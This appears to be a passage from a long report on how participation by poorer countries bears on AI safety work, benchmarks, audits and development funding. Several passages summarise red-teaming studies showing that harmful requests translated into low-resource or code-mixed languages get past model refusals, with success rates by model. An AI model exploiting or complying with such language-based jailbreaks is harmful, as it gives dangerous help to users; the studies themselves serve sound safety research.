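Adan thinks it is unfair to leave most countries out of decisions about AI systems, because people anywhere can use a system released by a company in a leading country to spread misinformation. One objection is that people may care more about whether rules protect them than about who wrote them. If wider talks delayed or weakened a safeguard, some of the people whom inclusion was meant to help would be harmed. Including a government also doesn't guarantee its citizens a say. The fairness argument is still a good reason to widen the forums that decide which risks are acceptable, but it offers much less guidance on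 who should do technical research.

The argument about consent, which the UN Advisory Body made, is that rules can fail if some countries reject them. In Adan's version, more countries matter as AI development gets cheaper, and they follow rules more faithfully if they helped write them. But rules that eventually need broad consent may not need it at the start. Adan grants that a small group's rules can spread, as happened with a minimum corporate tax that was discussed in the OECD and G20 and later expanded to more than 130 countries.

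Adan blames exclusion for the failure of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, which collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the European Parliament rejected in 2012. These examples are weak, because opposition inside rich countries explains both failures at least as well. Adan's warning about rival coalitions has held up better. Adan named China as a country that might court the governments left out, and 13 African states have since joined China's WAICO, though China might have founded it anyway.

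The argument about expertise is that people in poorer countries know things that safety researchers elsewhere don't, because some have labelled data for AI companies and many have dealt with problems that are rarer in rich countries. One reply is that a developer can learn about these problems without widening participation, by translating its tests or hiring speakers of other languages who live nearby, or can improve its models until the failures disappear. Tests in different languages show how far this has worked.

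### What happens outside English

Developers have mostly trained and tested their models' refusals in English. Early studies of ChatGPT and GPT-4 found harmful answers about three times as often in languages with little digital text to train on as in languages with a lot of it. Many of these low-resource languages have tens of millions of speakers.

Recent tests by native speakers suggest that refusal rates alone can be misleading. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four small open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. An AI judge sorted the answers into refusals, harmful help and unclear output, and Dahir, a native speaker, agreed with it on all 74 answers compared. The figures below are percentages.

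| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Harmful help in English | Harmful help in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |

For Somali speakers, these models are more often useless than dangerous. Refusals fell by 40 to 93 percentage points, but the number of answers that gave harmful help rose only from 21 to 30 out of 400. Nine of those 30 were coherent passages mainly in Somali. Most of the other answers were off-topic, garbled or in the wrong language. The models did little better with 50 harmless Somali questions. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of them, and the other three models to 2% or fewer.

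Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, found something similar in Yoruba. They assembled 400 harmful requests, 228 of them new and about Nigerian matters, translated them into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and had two native speakers of each language score the answers from six models. Refusal rates were as high as 69% in English and as low as zero in Yoruba, often because the models hadn't understood the requests. Aya 101, which its developer had trained on African languages, understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests. Other models did give harmful answers more often outside English. GPT-4o Mini had the widest gap, with a rate of harmful answers 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English.

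Checking comprehension was therefore essential. *LSR* (2026), an earlier benchmark for West African languages, used requests phrased as a native speaker might phrase them, but Anyanwu and colleagues point out that it tested a single model and didn't check whether the model understood. A model that can't understand Yoruba can't help anyone do harm in it, so safety could get worse as models improve if they learn the language before they learn to refuse harmful requests in it. Nigerian Pidgin may be an example, since it is closer to English and the rate of harmful answers in it reached 50%.

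The safety of AI answers in South Asian languages varies widely between models. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested ten models with culturally specific requests in 12 languages and rated 18.7% of the 60,000 answers unsafe. The rate was 49.5% for a Qwen model and 20.7% for GPT-4o, while 84% of Grok 3's answers were safe. These figures don't compare South Asian languages with English, but such a large difference between models suggests that developers' choices matter at least as much as the language.

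### Whether newer models have closed the gap

All the models in the Somali and Yoruba tests are small, old or both. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail, one of the best-known early tests, on 13 models, most of them from 2025. It compared three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with four high-resource ones, including English. Across all the models, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

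| Model | Unsafe answers in low-resource languages, minus high-resource (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that every model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but their own figure for Gemini contradicts this. Even so, the leading models no longer show the threefold difference found in the early studies.

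The safety gap between English and low-resource languages has reversed in some models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations and found 22 that were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. Many configurations were the same model with different randomness settings, so the 22 represent fewer distinct models. They included all 16 Grok configurations, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Grok failed to understand only about 2% of requests, so incomprehension doesn't explain the result. GPT models were still often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

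Both studies used the same 315 MultiJail requests, which have been public for years, and developers may have trained their models on them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal with a second set of requests, so such training probably doesn't fully explain the results. A bigger limitation is the choice of languages. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese have far more speakers than most of the world's languages, and good results in them don't show that a model is safe in Somali or Hausa. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) sorts African languages into four levels of readiness for safety benchmarks, based partly on interviews with native speakers. These levels could help researchers decide which languages to test next.

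Refusal is also only part of safety. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing multilingual benchmarks miss cases in which a model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. According to The Decoder, a July 2026 analysis by Anthropic found that Claude was warmest in Hindi and more rigorous in English and Russian, where it questioned assumptions and corrected details. Claude might therefore be less likely to challenge a false belief about a medicine in Hindi, though nobody seems to have tested this.

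The gap in refusals has largely closed for the leading models in the larger low-resource languages, at least up to the end of 2025. It remains in some cheap open-weight models, which are the ones a small company in Mogadishu or Ibadan can most easily afford to run.

### Whether it took local people

Proving that different staff would have closed a gap in coverage requires more than showing that the gap exists. Someone must have found or fixed a failure because they knew something the developer's own staff didn't, and others must have been unlikely to find it soon anyway.

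The narrowing is evidence against a strong version of the argument. The leading developers' models improved in Bengali and Swahili while the safety field stayed concentrated in a few countries. The developers may have relied on contractors who speak these languages, but most advocates have a broader kind of participation in mind. Discovering the problem did not depend on researchers in poorer countries either. A group at Brown University in the United States reported in 2023 that translating prompts into low-resource languages weakened GPT-4's safeguards.

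Some technical findings also favour a fix made centrally by the developer. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined models' internal activity in 23 languages. In most of those languages, a simple measure of that activity ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. If a model's internal activity already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, its developer may only need to strengthen the link between that activity and refusal, which takes less local knowledge than training the model to recognise what is harmful. This applies more to harms that are similar everywhere, such as weapons, than to an ethnic insult the developer has never heard of.

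Building a model locally does not guarantee that it is safe. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes the gap between English and other languages as widest in models built around lower-resource languages, such as India's Sarvam-30B. Of the four Korean-built models that Lee and colleagues tested on security risks, three gave more harmful answers than the median model, and the fourth refused about 19% of harmless requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a common training method meant to make a small model safer in Hausa instead cut its SafeQ score by 85–90%, apparently because the model became less fluent.

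Native speakers seem to make the most difference in judging answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two open-weight models in ten languages by members of the safety institute network, including Kenya. Results in other languages were within about 10–15% of those in English. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers about 15.0% of the answers in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the judge often accepted and the reviewers rejected.

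The need for human reviewers didn't follow national income. Japanese had the most disagreements, while Kiswahili was among the four languages with 5% or fewer. The reviewers also didn't have to live where people speak the language. India took no part, so another country's institute must have supplied the Telugu reviewers, and Canada's institute supplied the Cantonese ones. But location still had some effect. The Canadian team translated its requests for Hong Kong and then judged the answers by Canadian law, under which some of the copyright requests no longer involved anything illegal.

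*Going PLACES* (2026) is a better example of local knowledge changing what researchers found. It collected more than 26,000 failures of image-generating models with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India. The failures included breaches of religious norms, disregard for local customs and ominous symbols, none of which existing safety frameworks covered. A developer in California could have found some of these by asking, if it had known what to ask about.

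*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* comes from a team based mostly in India that has found safety failures and tested remedies. In one of the team's studies, models that looked safe on standard measures of toxicity still gave answers that local reviewers judged insensitive or harmful. Training on preferences collected from people in several cultures substantially reduced such answers. Another study tested requests that mix languages within a sentence, as many Hindi speakers do with English. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from about 9% in English to about 69% in mixed language, and a correction that required few resources recovered about 80% of the lost safety. These results are the closest thing to direct support for the argument about expertise, though neither shows that others would have missed the problem. The support would be stronger if a major developer had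 adopted one of the fixes.

### Audits of systems in local use

Tests of models miss most of what Orembo calls deployment risks, which come from how institutions use a system. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard's *Open Veins of AI Auditing* counted fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments published over ten years on AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audits in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

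The two Eticas writers blame funding more than a lack of skill. They say no regulator or major funder in these regions requires independent evaluation, so nobody pays for it and few people learn to do it. To show that the work is feasible, they cite 13 lighter assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific that a German development agency supported. Their explanation is plausible, but Eticas carries out audits and would benefit if funders required them. Published audits are also an incomplete measure, because clients keep many audits private, including in rich countries.

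Galdon Clavell and Magaard also claim that safety institutes are designed to monitor only the risks of frontier models, such as biological weapons and loss of control. This is overstated, because the joint test in ten languages covered privacy, ordinary crime and copyright in two open-weight models that were not at the frontier. However, it still tested models rather than systems in use.

Two Argentine cases show what local scrutiny can add. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed the published method of a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the province of Salta, and found contaminated training data and a biased database. In the city of Buenos Aires, two civil society groups went to court over a facial recognition system for finding fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations showed that officials had used it to run searches on more than 15,000 people who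 were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional.

Eticas, an outside auditor founded in Barcelona, found equally serious problems elsewhere in Latin America, in a model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The model's developers reported a score of 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children. But at the threshold for alerts, it missed 27% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its developers had left them out of the training data. Eticas could find these problems because an international funder paid for the audit and arranged access to the data.

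The institutions that commissioned the outsiders' report never released it, and Eticas doesn't know whether anyone acted on the findings. In Buenos Aires, however, local groups could bring a constitutional case and had a reason to keep going. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that local participants' advantage may lie more in being able to make someone respond to a failure than in noticing it.

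### The case for concentration

The opposite view is that safety work does the most good near the companies that build frontier models. A few developers make the models that much of the world uses, so one improvement in San Francisco can reach users in a hundred countries. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse to help with one kind of harm usually refuse others, which suggests that a general improvement to refusals would spread across topics. Adan reports a similar argument about governance, that agreement among the few countries with leading developers might remove much of the global risk, at least for now.

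Close contact probably also speeds up some technical work. Colleagues in the same building can tell each other about unpublished failed experiments, and a developer is more likely to give access to an unreleased model to people its staff know. Neither advantage matters much for testing a released model.

Limited funds can be a reason either to concentrate research in wealthy countries or to spread it more widely. If a researcher in San Francisco costs $200,000 a year and one in Nairobi costs $50,000, the first has to contribute more than four times as much to be the better use of the money. That is easy to believe for work inside a frontier developer, but almost certainly false for judging answers in Kiswahili. The difference in salary matters less if the scarce resource is the time of mentors and grantmakers, because a researcher in Nairobi needs as much of it as one in San Francisco. Several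 safety funders seem to be shorter of staff than of money, which makes concentrating research look better in the short run but also gives them a reason to train evaluators elsewhere.

The two views are partly compatible because they fit different tasks. Concentrating researchers in a few places suits work on training methods and unreleased models, while involving people on the spot suits work on local law, unfamiliar harms and systems in public use. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how many serious failures fall into the second group.

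### Evidence that would decide

A developer could test fairly cheaply whether wider participation changes safety results. It could give the same model, budget and time to its own staff, to native speakers of a country's language who live near its offices, and to researchers in that country, and ask each team to look for failures. Experts would then rate how serious each failure was without knowing which team had found it. Comparing the two groups of native speakers would separate the value of knowing the language from the value of living where people use it.

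The overlap between teams is informative too. If one team finds *a* failures, another finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total number is

total failures ≈ (*a* × *b*) ÷ *m*

Suppose the developer's staff find 60 failures and the local team finds 40. If 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80, and the local team has added ten that the staff missed. If only five are on both, the estimated total is 480, and the local team has added 35. These estimates assume that the teams search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. Neither assumption will be quite true, so the number of serious failures that only one team found is a safer guide than the estimated total.

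Finding more failures would improve safety only if the developer fixed them, so it would need to record which reports led to a change and test the same languages again after the next model came out. The case for hiring elsewhere on grounds of expertise would be weak if the developer's own staff would have found nearly all the failures within a few months. But if local teams kept finding serious failures that persisted across several new models, concentrating the work in wealthy countries would be causing deaths or financial losses that a modest budget could prevent.

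The argument about consent needs a different test. Researchers could compare how well the G7 countries and the later endorsers carry out the Hiroshima code. They would have to match countries by wealth and administrative capacity, since rich governments find most rules easier to apply. An agreement that some poorer countries helped draft and similar countries joined later would allow a much cleaner comparison.

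## Who directs projects meant to spread AI's benefits

Few people in low- and middle-income countries work in AI safety, but projects meant to spread AI's benefits can hardly run without people from these countries. They use health apps, label crop photographs and introduce researchers to villages. They can do this without having any say in the project, so counting participants is misleading. A more useful test is who chooses the problem, who controls the money and who owns the result.

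### Language models in health care

*Analyzing Diversity in Healthcare LLM Research* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines the authors' countries and the funders of 1,274 articles on language models in medicine, published between January 2021 and July 2024. High-income North America accounted for 57.07% of contributions (5,620 of 9,848) and African low- and middle-income countries for 0.31% (31). Restrepo and colleagues call these contributions papers, but the total is nearly eight times the number of articles, so they are probably counting authors.

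Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) made 12.9% of all contributions. Asian countries, mainly China, made more than 90% of those, and all other LMICs together made about 1% of the total. Africa's representation ratio was about 0.02, roughly the same as for low- and lower-middle-income countries at the main machine learning conferences. If African researchers were avoiding safety because they preferred health, more of them should have appeared among these contributors. This test is imperfect because many of the articles concern hospitals in rich countries and have little to do with spreading benefits.

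Funding was slightly more skewed than authorship. Of 519 funding records, 59.15% came from high-income North America, 11.8% came from LMICs, and only one record came from Africa. That is too few to show that Africa does worse in funding than in authorship, since matching its share of authorship would have taken only one or two records. Each record counts equally, whether the grant was $10,000 or $10 million. All these figures are a dated baseline, because they stop in mid-2024 and the technology has changed a great deal since.

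### How much money there is

Estimates of funding for AI projects in poorer countries differ more than tenfold. Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good*, which Coefficient Giving commissioned, puts philanthropy and aid for such projects at about $302 million since 2017, or $33 million a year. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) puts it at $350–600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. Rethink Priorities thought there was less than a 5% chance that its figure was wrong by more than a factor of ten.

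The lower estimate is probably too low. It starts from *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025), which collected 35 calls for proposals and grant announcements worth about $410 million, mainly through Google searches in English. Rethink Priorities removed the programmes for rich countries and counted half the money in those open to everyone. This method misses any funder that doesn't publish a call or announcement stating an amount, and averaging over nine years hides recent growth.

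*McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (Cheney, 2025) reports that the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy that specialises in AI, gave more than $75 million in 2025. It made 149 grants in 13 countries, averaging about $500,000. If 45% of the money was for LMICs, this one foundation would match Rethink Priorities' annual figure for the whole field. Digital Green received money to expand an AI advice service for small farmers, and Direct Relief to improve its forecasts of medical needs in emergencies. A UN office received support to plan centres that would help narrow the gap in access to AI.

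All the funders that Lin and colleagues found were in high-income countries, and 26 of the 35 documents had an American funder. Fourteen of the programmes were specifically for South Africa, Africa as a whole, Latin America or LMICs. An English search would miss many Indian, Brazilian and Chinese funders, so funders are less concentrated in high-income countries than they are in this sample.

When funders asked for community involvement in these documents, they usually meant late consultation, when people could comment on a project but not change its scope. Lin and colleagues studied what funders wrote rather than what grantees did, and a good team may involve communities more than its funder requires. But they also cite interviews with eight decision-makers in development projects, which found that communities rarely had any part in choosing grants.

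### Canada and Britain's AI for Development programme

AI for Development (AI4D) is one of the larger public programmes. It grew out of work in Africa that IDRC, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, began with Sweden's aid agency in 2020. The 2023 Bletchley summit is best known for its warnings about catastrophe, but a £38 million partnership that brought Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) into the programme was also announced there, according to AI4D.

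The programme has since grown. In its annual review, FCDO (2025) values it at £53 million, or £63.6 million with IDRC's contribution, through March 2029. That is about £13 million a year.

AI4D pays for research laboratories, policy institutes and small grants, and helps promising tools reach more people. One of its projects is PROMPTS, Jacaranda Health's app for mothers, which appears in FCDO's *Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*. Another is an observatory on responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia, which the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia and three other organisations launched in February 2026, according to LIRNEasia's *AI4D Archives*.

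The donors choose the broad themes, which IDRC lists as health, education, agriculture, gender equality and adapting to climate change, and grantees propose projects within them. This gives a laboratory at an African university more freedom than a partner testing an app designed in London, but less than it would have with a budget from its own government, because the donors also decide whether to renew the grant.

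FCDO gave the programme an A+ in the 2025 review, meaning that outputs moderately exceeded expectations. FCDO assessed its own programme after one year, and the grade covers outputs such as datasets, not effects such as healthier patients or better harvests.

FCDO and IDRC also coordinate with other donors through the AI4D Funders Collaborative. Its seven partners, all from high-income countries, include the Gates Foundation and the German, Japanese and Swedish aid agencies. Together they have committed more than $100 million, according to Rethink Priorities, which estimates a roughly 70% chance that government aid for this work will fall over the next five to ten years and expects Britain's role to shrink. A laboratory in Africa could therefore lose its budget because of a decision in London unrelated to its work.

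Africa gets most of the attention. Lin and colleagues found nine programmes for Africa and two for Latin America, and ICTworks reports research by Toupin and Siad showing that writers who use the term "AI4D" usually mean Africa. The Asian observatory partly offsets this imbalance.

### How little reaches local organisations directly

According to a widely quoted figure, only about 13% of American foundations' international giving reaches organisations registered in the country where they carry out the work. Vota (2026), in *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, uses this figure to argue that new fortunes from AI will mostly pass through the usual Northern intermediaries.

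The figure comes from *The State of Global Giving by U.S. Foundations* (2022), produced by the Council on Foundations and Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on grants. It covers grants for all causes, not just AI, from 2016 to 2019, and was up slightly from about 12% in 2011–2015. Another 26% went through intermediaries based outside the United States, which leaves about 61% for recipients inside it. The Gates Foundation accounted for 44% of the total, so its choices strongly affect these shares.

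Even 13% overstates what poorer countries received, because it includes, for example, a Canadian charity working in Canada. According to Council on Foundations' *Advancing Locally Led Development*, the share of this direct giving that went to the "Global South" fell from 64% in 2016 to 40% in 2019. Multiplying the shares gives

0.13 × 0.64 ≈ 8% in 2016, and 0.13 × 0.40 ≈ 5% in 2019

if the 13% held in each year. Vota imagines $17 billion a year in AI philanthropy and calculates that local organisations in the South would get $2.2 billion of it at the old rate. On the Council's own figures it would be roughly $0.9–1.4 billion.

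Intermediaries check recipients, handle foreign paperwork and can divide a large grant among groups too small to receive it whole. Some of their money presumably reaches local organisations. But the intermediary negotiates with the funder, so local groups often join after the budget and aims are set.

The OpenAI Foundation has shown that a large funder can reach small organisations without this arrangement. Its People-First AI Fund gave $40.5 million to 208 community groups and limited applications to organisations with annual budgets of $500,000 to $10 million. The rules required all the groups to be American. Vota argues that a health charity in Kisumu, Kenya, could manage such a grant as easily as one in Cleveland, and that American foundations have long had a legal procedure for treating a foreign organisation as equivalent to a domestic charity. The fund may have been intended for American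 groups from the start, but its design would work elsewhere.

### What holds projects back

In New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), Kapur and Rosenberg used interviews, surveys and case studies to examine why some AI tools in the Global South come into regular use and others don't. They conclude that fitting a tool to the institutions and routines around it matters more than the model's benchmark scores. They also find that adoption gaps are worst for people who are already excluded, particularly women.

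Scarcity sometimes helped, in their account, because it pushed builders to engineer cheaply, write software that runs on local devices and involve users in collecting data. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026) cites InkubaLM, a small South African model for languages including Swahili, Hausa and Zulu, as an example of such frugal design.

Case studies can show how a tool failed to fit a clinic's working day, but they are less useful for showing how often this happens or whether a better model would have rescued the project. Rethink Priorities provides some independent support, having drawn on publications, 13 interviews and its own brainstorming to list 60 barriers to such projects. Only six were specific to AI, while 34, such as a new minister dropping a predecessor's scheme, would affect almost any development project.

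But the number of barriers doesn't show how much each one matters, and the first on Rethink Priorities' list of top barriers is specific to AI. Models lack data on local languages, crops and diseases. A farm advice service built on one of the small models that Dahir tested in Somali would fail even if it fit the farmer's routine. Kapur and Rosenberg's conclusion is more convincing for languages that models already handle well.

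Many projects choose the wrong problem. One person interviewed for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* said that the problem technologists think they are solving may not be one the community has. Other interviewees said projects ran out of money later, because grants paid for a prototype that the partner organisation couldn't afford to host or maintain.

Letting local partners choose would not remove the pressure to use AI. *Come to us first* (2024), an interview study of community organisations in AI partnerships, found that the organisations were drawn to the technology and wanted to keep pace with the private sector. Funding can add to this pressure, because a nonprofit that knows a funder will pay for a chatbot but not for two more nurses has a reason to conclude that it needs a chatbot. The study's recommendations include longer grants and money for engaging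 with communities as well as for new tools.

### Masakhane and a call from abroad

Masakhane, the community of African language researchers, started from a problem its members knew firsthand. Translation software worked badly or not at all in many African languages. Volunteers, some with no research training, gathered translations, trained models and judged the output. In 2020 they published benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, along with data and code. People who spoke the languages chose the problem and did much of the work, and they could tell whether a translation was good by reading it.

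A call for projects from the Innovation Fund of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, began with the method. It asked for projects using data science or AI that would "benefit humanity", and suggested applying deep learning to satellite images to map schools, health centres and roads. Lin and colleagues point out that it didn't explain who would benefit from the map, or how. A ministry with poor records might well want one, but a team could also meet every technical target with a map that nobody had asked for. Masakhane, by contrast, had users among its members from the start.

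Masakhane has less control over money. Its African Languages Hub now makes its own grants, and AI4D advertised a call for proposals with a January 2026 deadline. An African organisation can therefore choose among African language projects, which is unusual in this field. But the hub still seems to depend on foreign donors, probably including AI4D, so those donors ultimately decide how much it can spend.

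Communities must also decide whether to share their language data openly or control who uses it. Masakhane published its early data openly, so a student in Kano can build on it without asking anyone, as can a company in California that may earn money from the result and owe the translators nothing. Brookings reports that Māori groups in New Zealand refused to join projects meant to bring under-represented languages into AI because they distrusted technology companies' use of indigenous knowledge, and that they are drawing up their own rules for Māori data. Withholding data gives a community something to bargain with, but may also leave its language with worse tools for longer.

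Rethink Priorities favours a mixed approach for languages such as Swahili, in which nonprofits adapt existing frontier models. Of the 23 remedies it considered, this was the only one in which it had even medium confidence. Adapting a model avoids the enormous cost of building one from scratch, but the original developer would still set the price and could withdraw the model.

Masakhane and one call for proposals are too few examples to establish that local direction generally produces better results. Policy research provides some further evidence. A study cited by Rethink Priorities found that governments used the findings of about 20% of projects that had policymakers as partners, and 3% of those that didn't. Part of that difference must be because officials join projects whose findings they already intend to use, but that may itself be a reason to let users choose the problem.

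### Whether benefit work feeds safety work

Benefit projects could train people who later move into safety and governance, or they could draw the few available specialists away from that work. Some people and money move between the two fields. Darlington Akogo, for example, has worked on both health AI and the risk of misuse. AI4D has taken over an index of countries' work on responsible AI and supports policy institutes. According to fundsforNGOs (2025), its laboratories include a new African safety hub in Cape Town.

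Benefit projects and safety work also compete for the same people. A shortage of AI talent appears as a barrier in six of the 13 publications that Rethink Priorities examined closely. Someone who can adapt a language model to Hausa could spend the year working full-time on advice for pregnant women or on testing safeguards, but not on both. For now, Africa has so few paid safety jobs that a health project is more likely to keep such a person in African AI than to take them from a safety group. This would change if safety funders began hiring many people there. A five-year study of the people who pass through AI4D's laboratories would show which effect is larger.

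Some funders have begun to support safety and benefit work together. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on AI's risks and benefits for people in LMICs, including research, policy and field-building. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) stresses that the call was not for developing new AI tools for particular health problems. The grants could pay a health specialist in Nairobi to work on governance, which few benefit grants would do.

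Independent evaluation could create many more such jobs, because checking whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice is both benefit work and safety work. Major funders don't seem to require it yet. If they spent 2% of the estimated $350–600 million a year on it, that $7–12 million would pay for 140–240 evaluators at $50,000 each, many times the number of people known to work on AI safety in Africa. If the yearly total is instead $33 million, as Rethink Priorities estimates, 2% would pay for about 13 evaluators.

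## Proposals for wider participation and what has been tried

If funders did start paying for independent evaluators in poorer countries, those evaluators would still need training, employers and access to the models. Most proposals for wider participation try to supply one of these. The schemes tried so far are mostly small and recent, and their organisers report what they did much more often than what changed as a result.

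### Fellowships and local groups

The best-documented programme is the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, which ran in Cape Town from January to April 2026. Its fellows studied subjects such as interactions among many AI agents. AI Safety South Africa, a local group, ran it with the University of Cape Town and two foreign organisations. More than 1,000 people applied, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, and ten got in, according to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. That is about one in 100, compared with roughly one in 18 at MATS, a much larger programme.

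The ten fellows came from eight countries, six of which are outside Africa, so at most four of the fellows can have been African. The programme was held in Africa but was not mainly for Africans, because the organisers wanted to connect Cape Town with researchers abroad and to host people who can't easily get visas for the usual hubs. Anyone who cites the fellowship as evidence of African participation should therefore count no more than four fellows.

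Each place cost about $20,500. Stipends made up 46% of that, or roughly $3,100 a month. Computing made up 2%, or about $410, which is another sign that computing power isn't the main obstacle for this kind of work. One per cent of what safety funders expect to give away in 2026 would pay for about 900 such places, but programmes would run out of mentors long before they ran out of money. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight mentors, all of whom appear to work in high-income countries.

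The organisers had not secured most of the money when they advertised. They had $30,000 from one fund and a $100,000 pledge from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which required them to raise another $35,000 but seemed likely to waive that condition. The grant and the pledge together were enough for six fellows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later contributed too. Every funder named is foreign, as are the two that Manifund lists for AI Safety South Africa's other work: Open Philanthropy ($117,000) and the UK AI Security Institute ($134,000).

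The fellows produced research posters and presented some of their work to more than 80 guests. It is too early to know how the fellowship affected their careers. AI Safety South Africa had earlier reported helping at least ten people decide to move their careers into AI safety, including a MATS fellow and a software engineer at BlueDot Impact.

Those two successes also illustrate the objection that training contributes to emigration, since most jobs at BlueDot are abroad. Okolo and Raji (2026) point out in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that technology companies in richer countries offer salaries and equipment that organisations elsewhere find hard to match.

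How much emigration matters depends on what the training is for. If the aim is to make frontier models safer, a Kenyan researcher contributes as much in London as in Nairobi, and may contribute more. If the aim is to help Kenya regulate AI, someone who leaves is mostly a loss, although emigrants can vouch for people at home whom funders have never heard of. Programmes that train people for work tied to a place probably lose fewer of them. One of the seven governance topics that ILINA suggests to its fellows is advising African policymakers, and fellows who do that work would have little reason to move to Berkeley.

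ILINA's junior fellowship, for recent African graduates, combines a seminar with mentored research. In Manifund's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, the organisers ask for money to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere, and to send fellows to conferences. They say ILINA has a good record of getting Africans into top fellowships and leading governance organisations, but they give no numbers. One commenter supported the request because they already knew Cecil Abungu's work, an advantage that a newer group with an unknown founder wouldn't have. The money had to pass through ILINA's fiscal sponsor, an American charity called BERI.

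Condor Camp, a short course for students held in South Africa in 2024, surveyed its roughly 25 participants before and after. According to results posted on Manifund, the number who saw lack of knowledge as a barrier to entering AI safety fell from 15 to 8, while the number worried about their lack of contacts fell only from 11 to 9. Six participants later helped found safety groups at two South African universities, and about two reached the later stages of selection for further programmes. These figures are weak evidence of a lasting effect because there was no comparison group and participants answered the second survey at the end of the camp, when enthusiasm is probably highest. Still, the larger drop in concern about knowledge is what one would expect if courses teach the subject well but don't introduce people to employers.

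Smaller groups elsewhere have similar ambitions and far less money. A Nepali group received more than 70 applications within a week for its opening event and selected 50 people. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Nepal*, the group's planned five-week fellowship and three months of mentoring would cost $11,027. That is a little over half the price of one place in Cape Town. A volunteer group in East Africa taught learners from seven countries but had to turn many applicants away because it had too few facilitators. It warned that it might become inactive without funding, according to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa*.

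This demand suggests that people in poorer countries do not simply prefer other subjects, though the Cape Town applicants came from all over the world and some surely wanted any funded research post. Having more applicants than places also makes it possible to test whether the training works. AI Safety South Africa could choose twice as many finalists as it has places, select fellows from them by lottery, and check five years later how many in each group work on AI safety. If 20% of those who missed out did so anyway and the fellowship raised this to 50%, detecting the difference would take about 40 people in each group, or four cohorts of the 2026 size. Several small programmes could reach that number sooner by pooling their results.

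### Moving the conference

Other organisers have tried to bring conferences closer to researchers outside wealthy countries. In 2023 ICLR was held in Kigali, Rwanda, the first time any of the three main machine learning conferences had been held in Africa. In 2025 NeurIPS, whose main site was in San Diego, added a second site in Mexico City where authors who couldn't enter the United States could present.

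Neither move changed how reviewers choose papers, so the authorship figures are unsurprising. At ICLR 2026, three years after Kigali, low- and lower-middle-income countries still had only about 1% of the papers, about the same share as at NeurIPS 2025. But those figures wouldn't include a student from Kampala who went to Kigali without a paper and met a future supervisor there. The right measure is attendance by country of residence, compared with the years before and after, along with what the new attendees went on to do.

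African researchers also run their own meeting, the Deep Learning Indaba. More than 600 people attended it in Dakar, Senegal, in September 2024, and half of them were women, according to FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025). The AI4D programme paid for translation so that French speakers could follow. The Indaba has also inspired local offshoots, called IndabaX, in many African countries. People who meet every year can plan to work together, while a global conference held in Africa once may leave little behind. But the Indaba attracts fewer of the American and European employers and funders whom newcomers to AI safety need to meet, so it does not replace global conferences.

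### The African agenda and its hub

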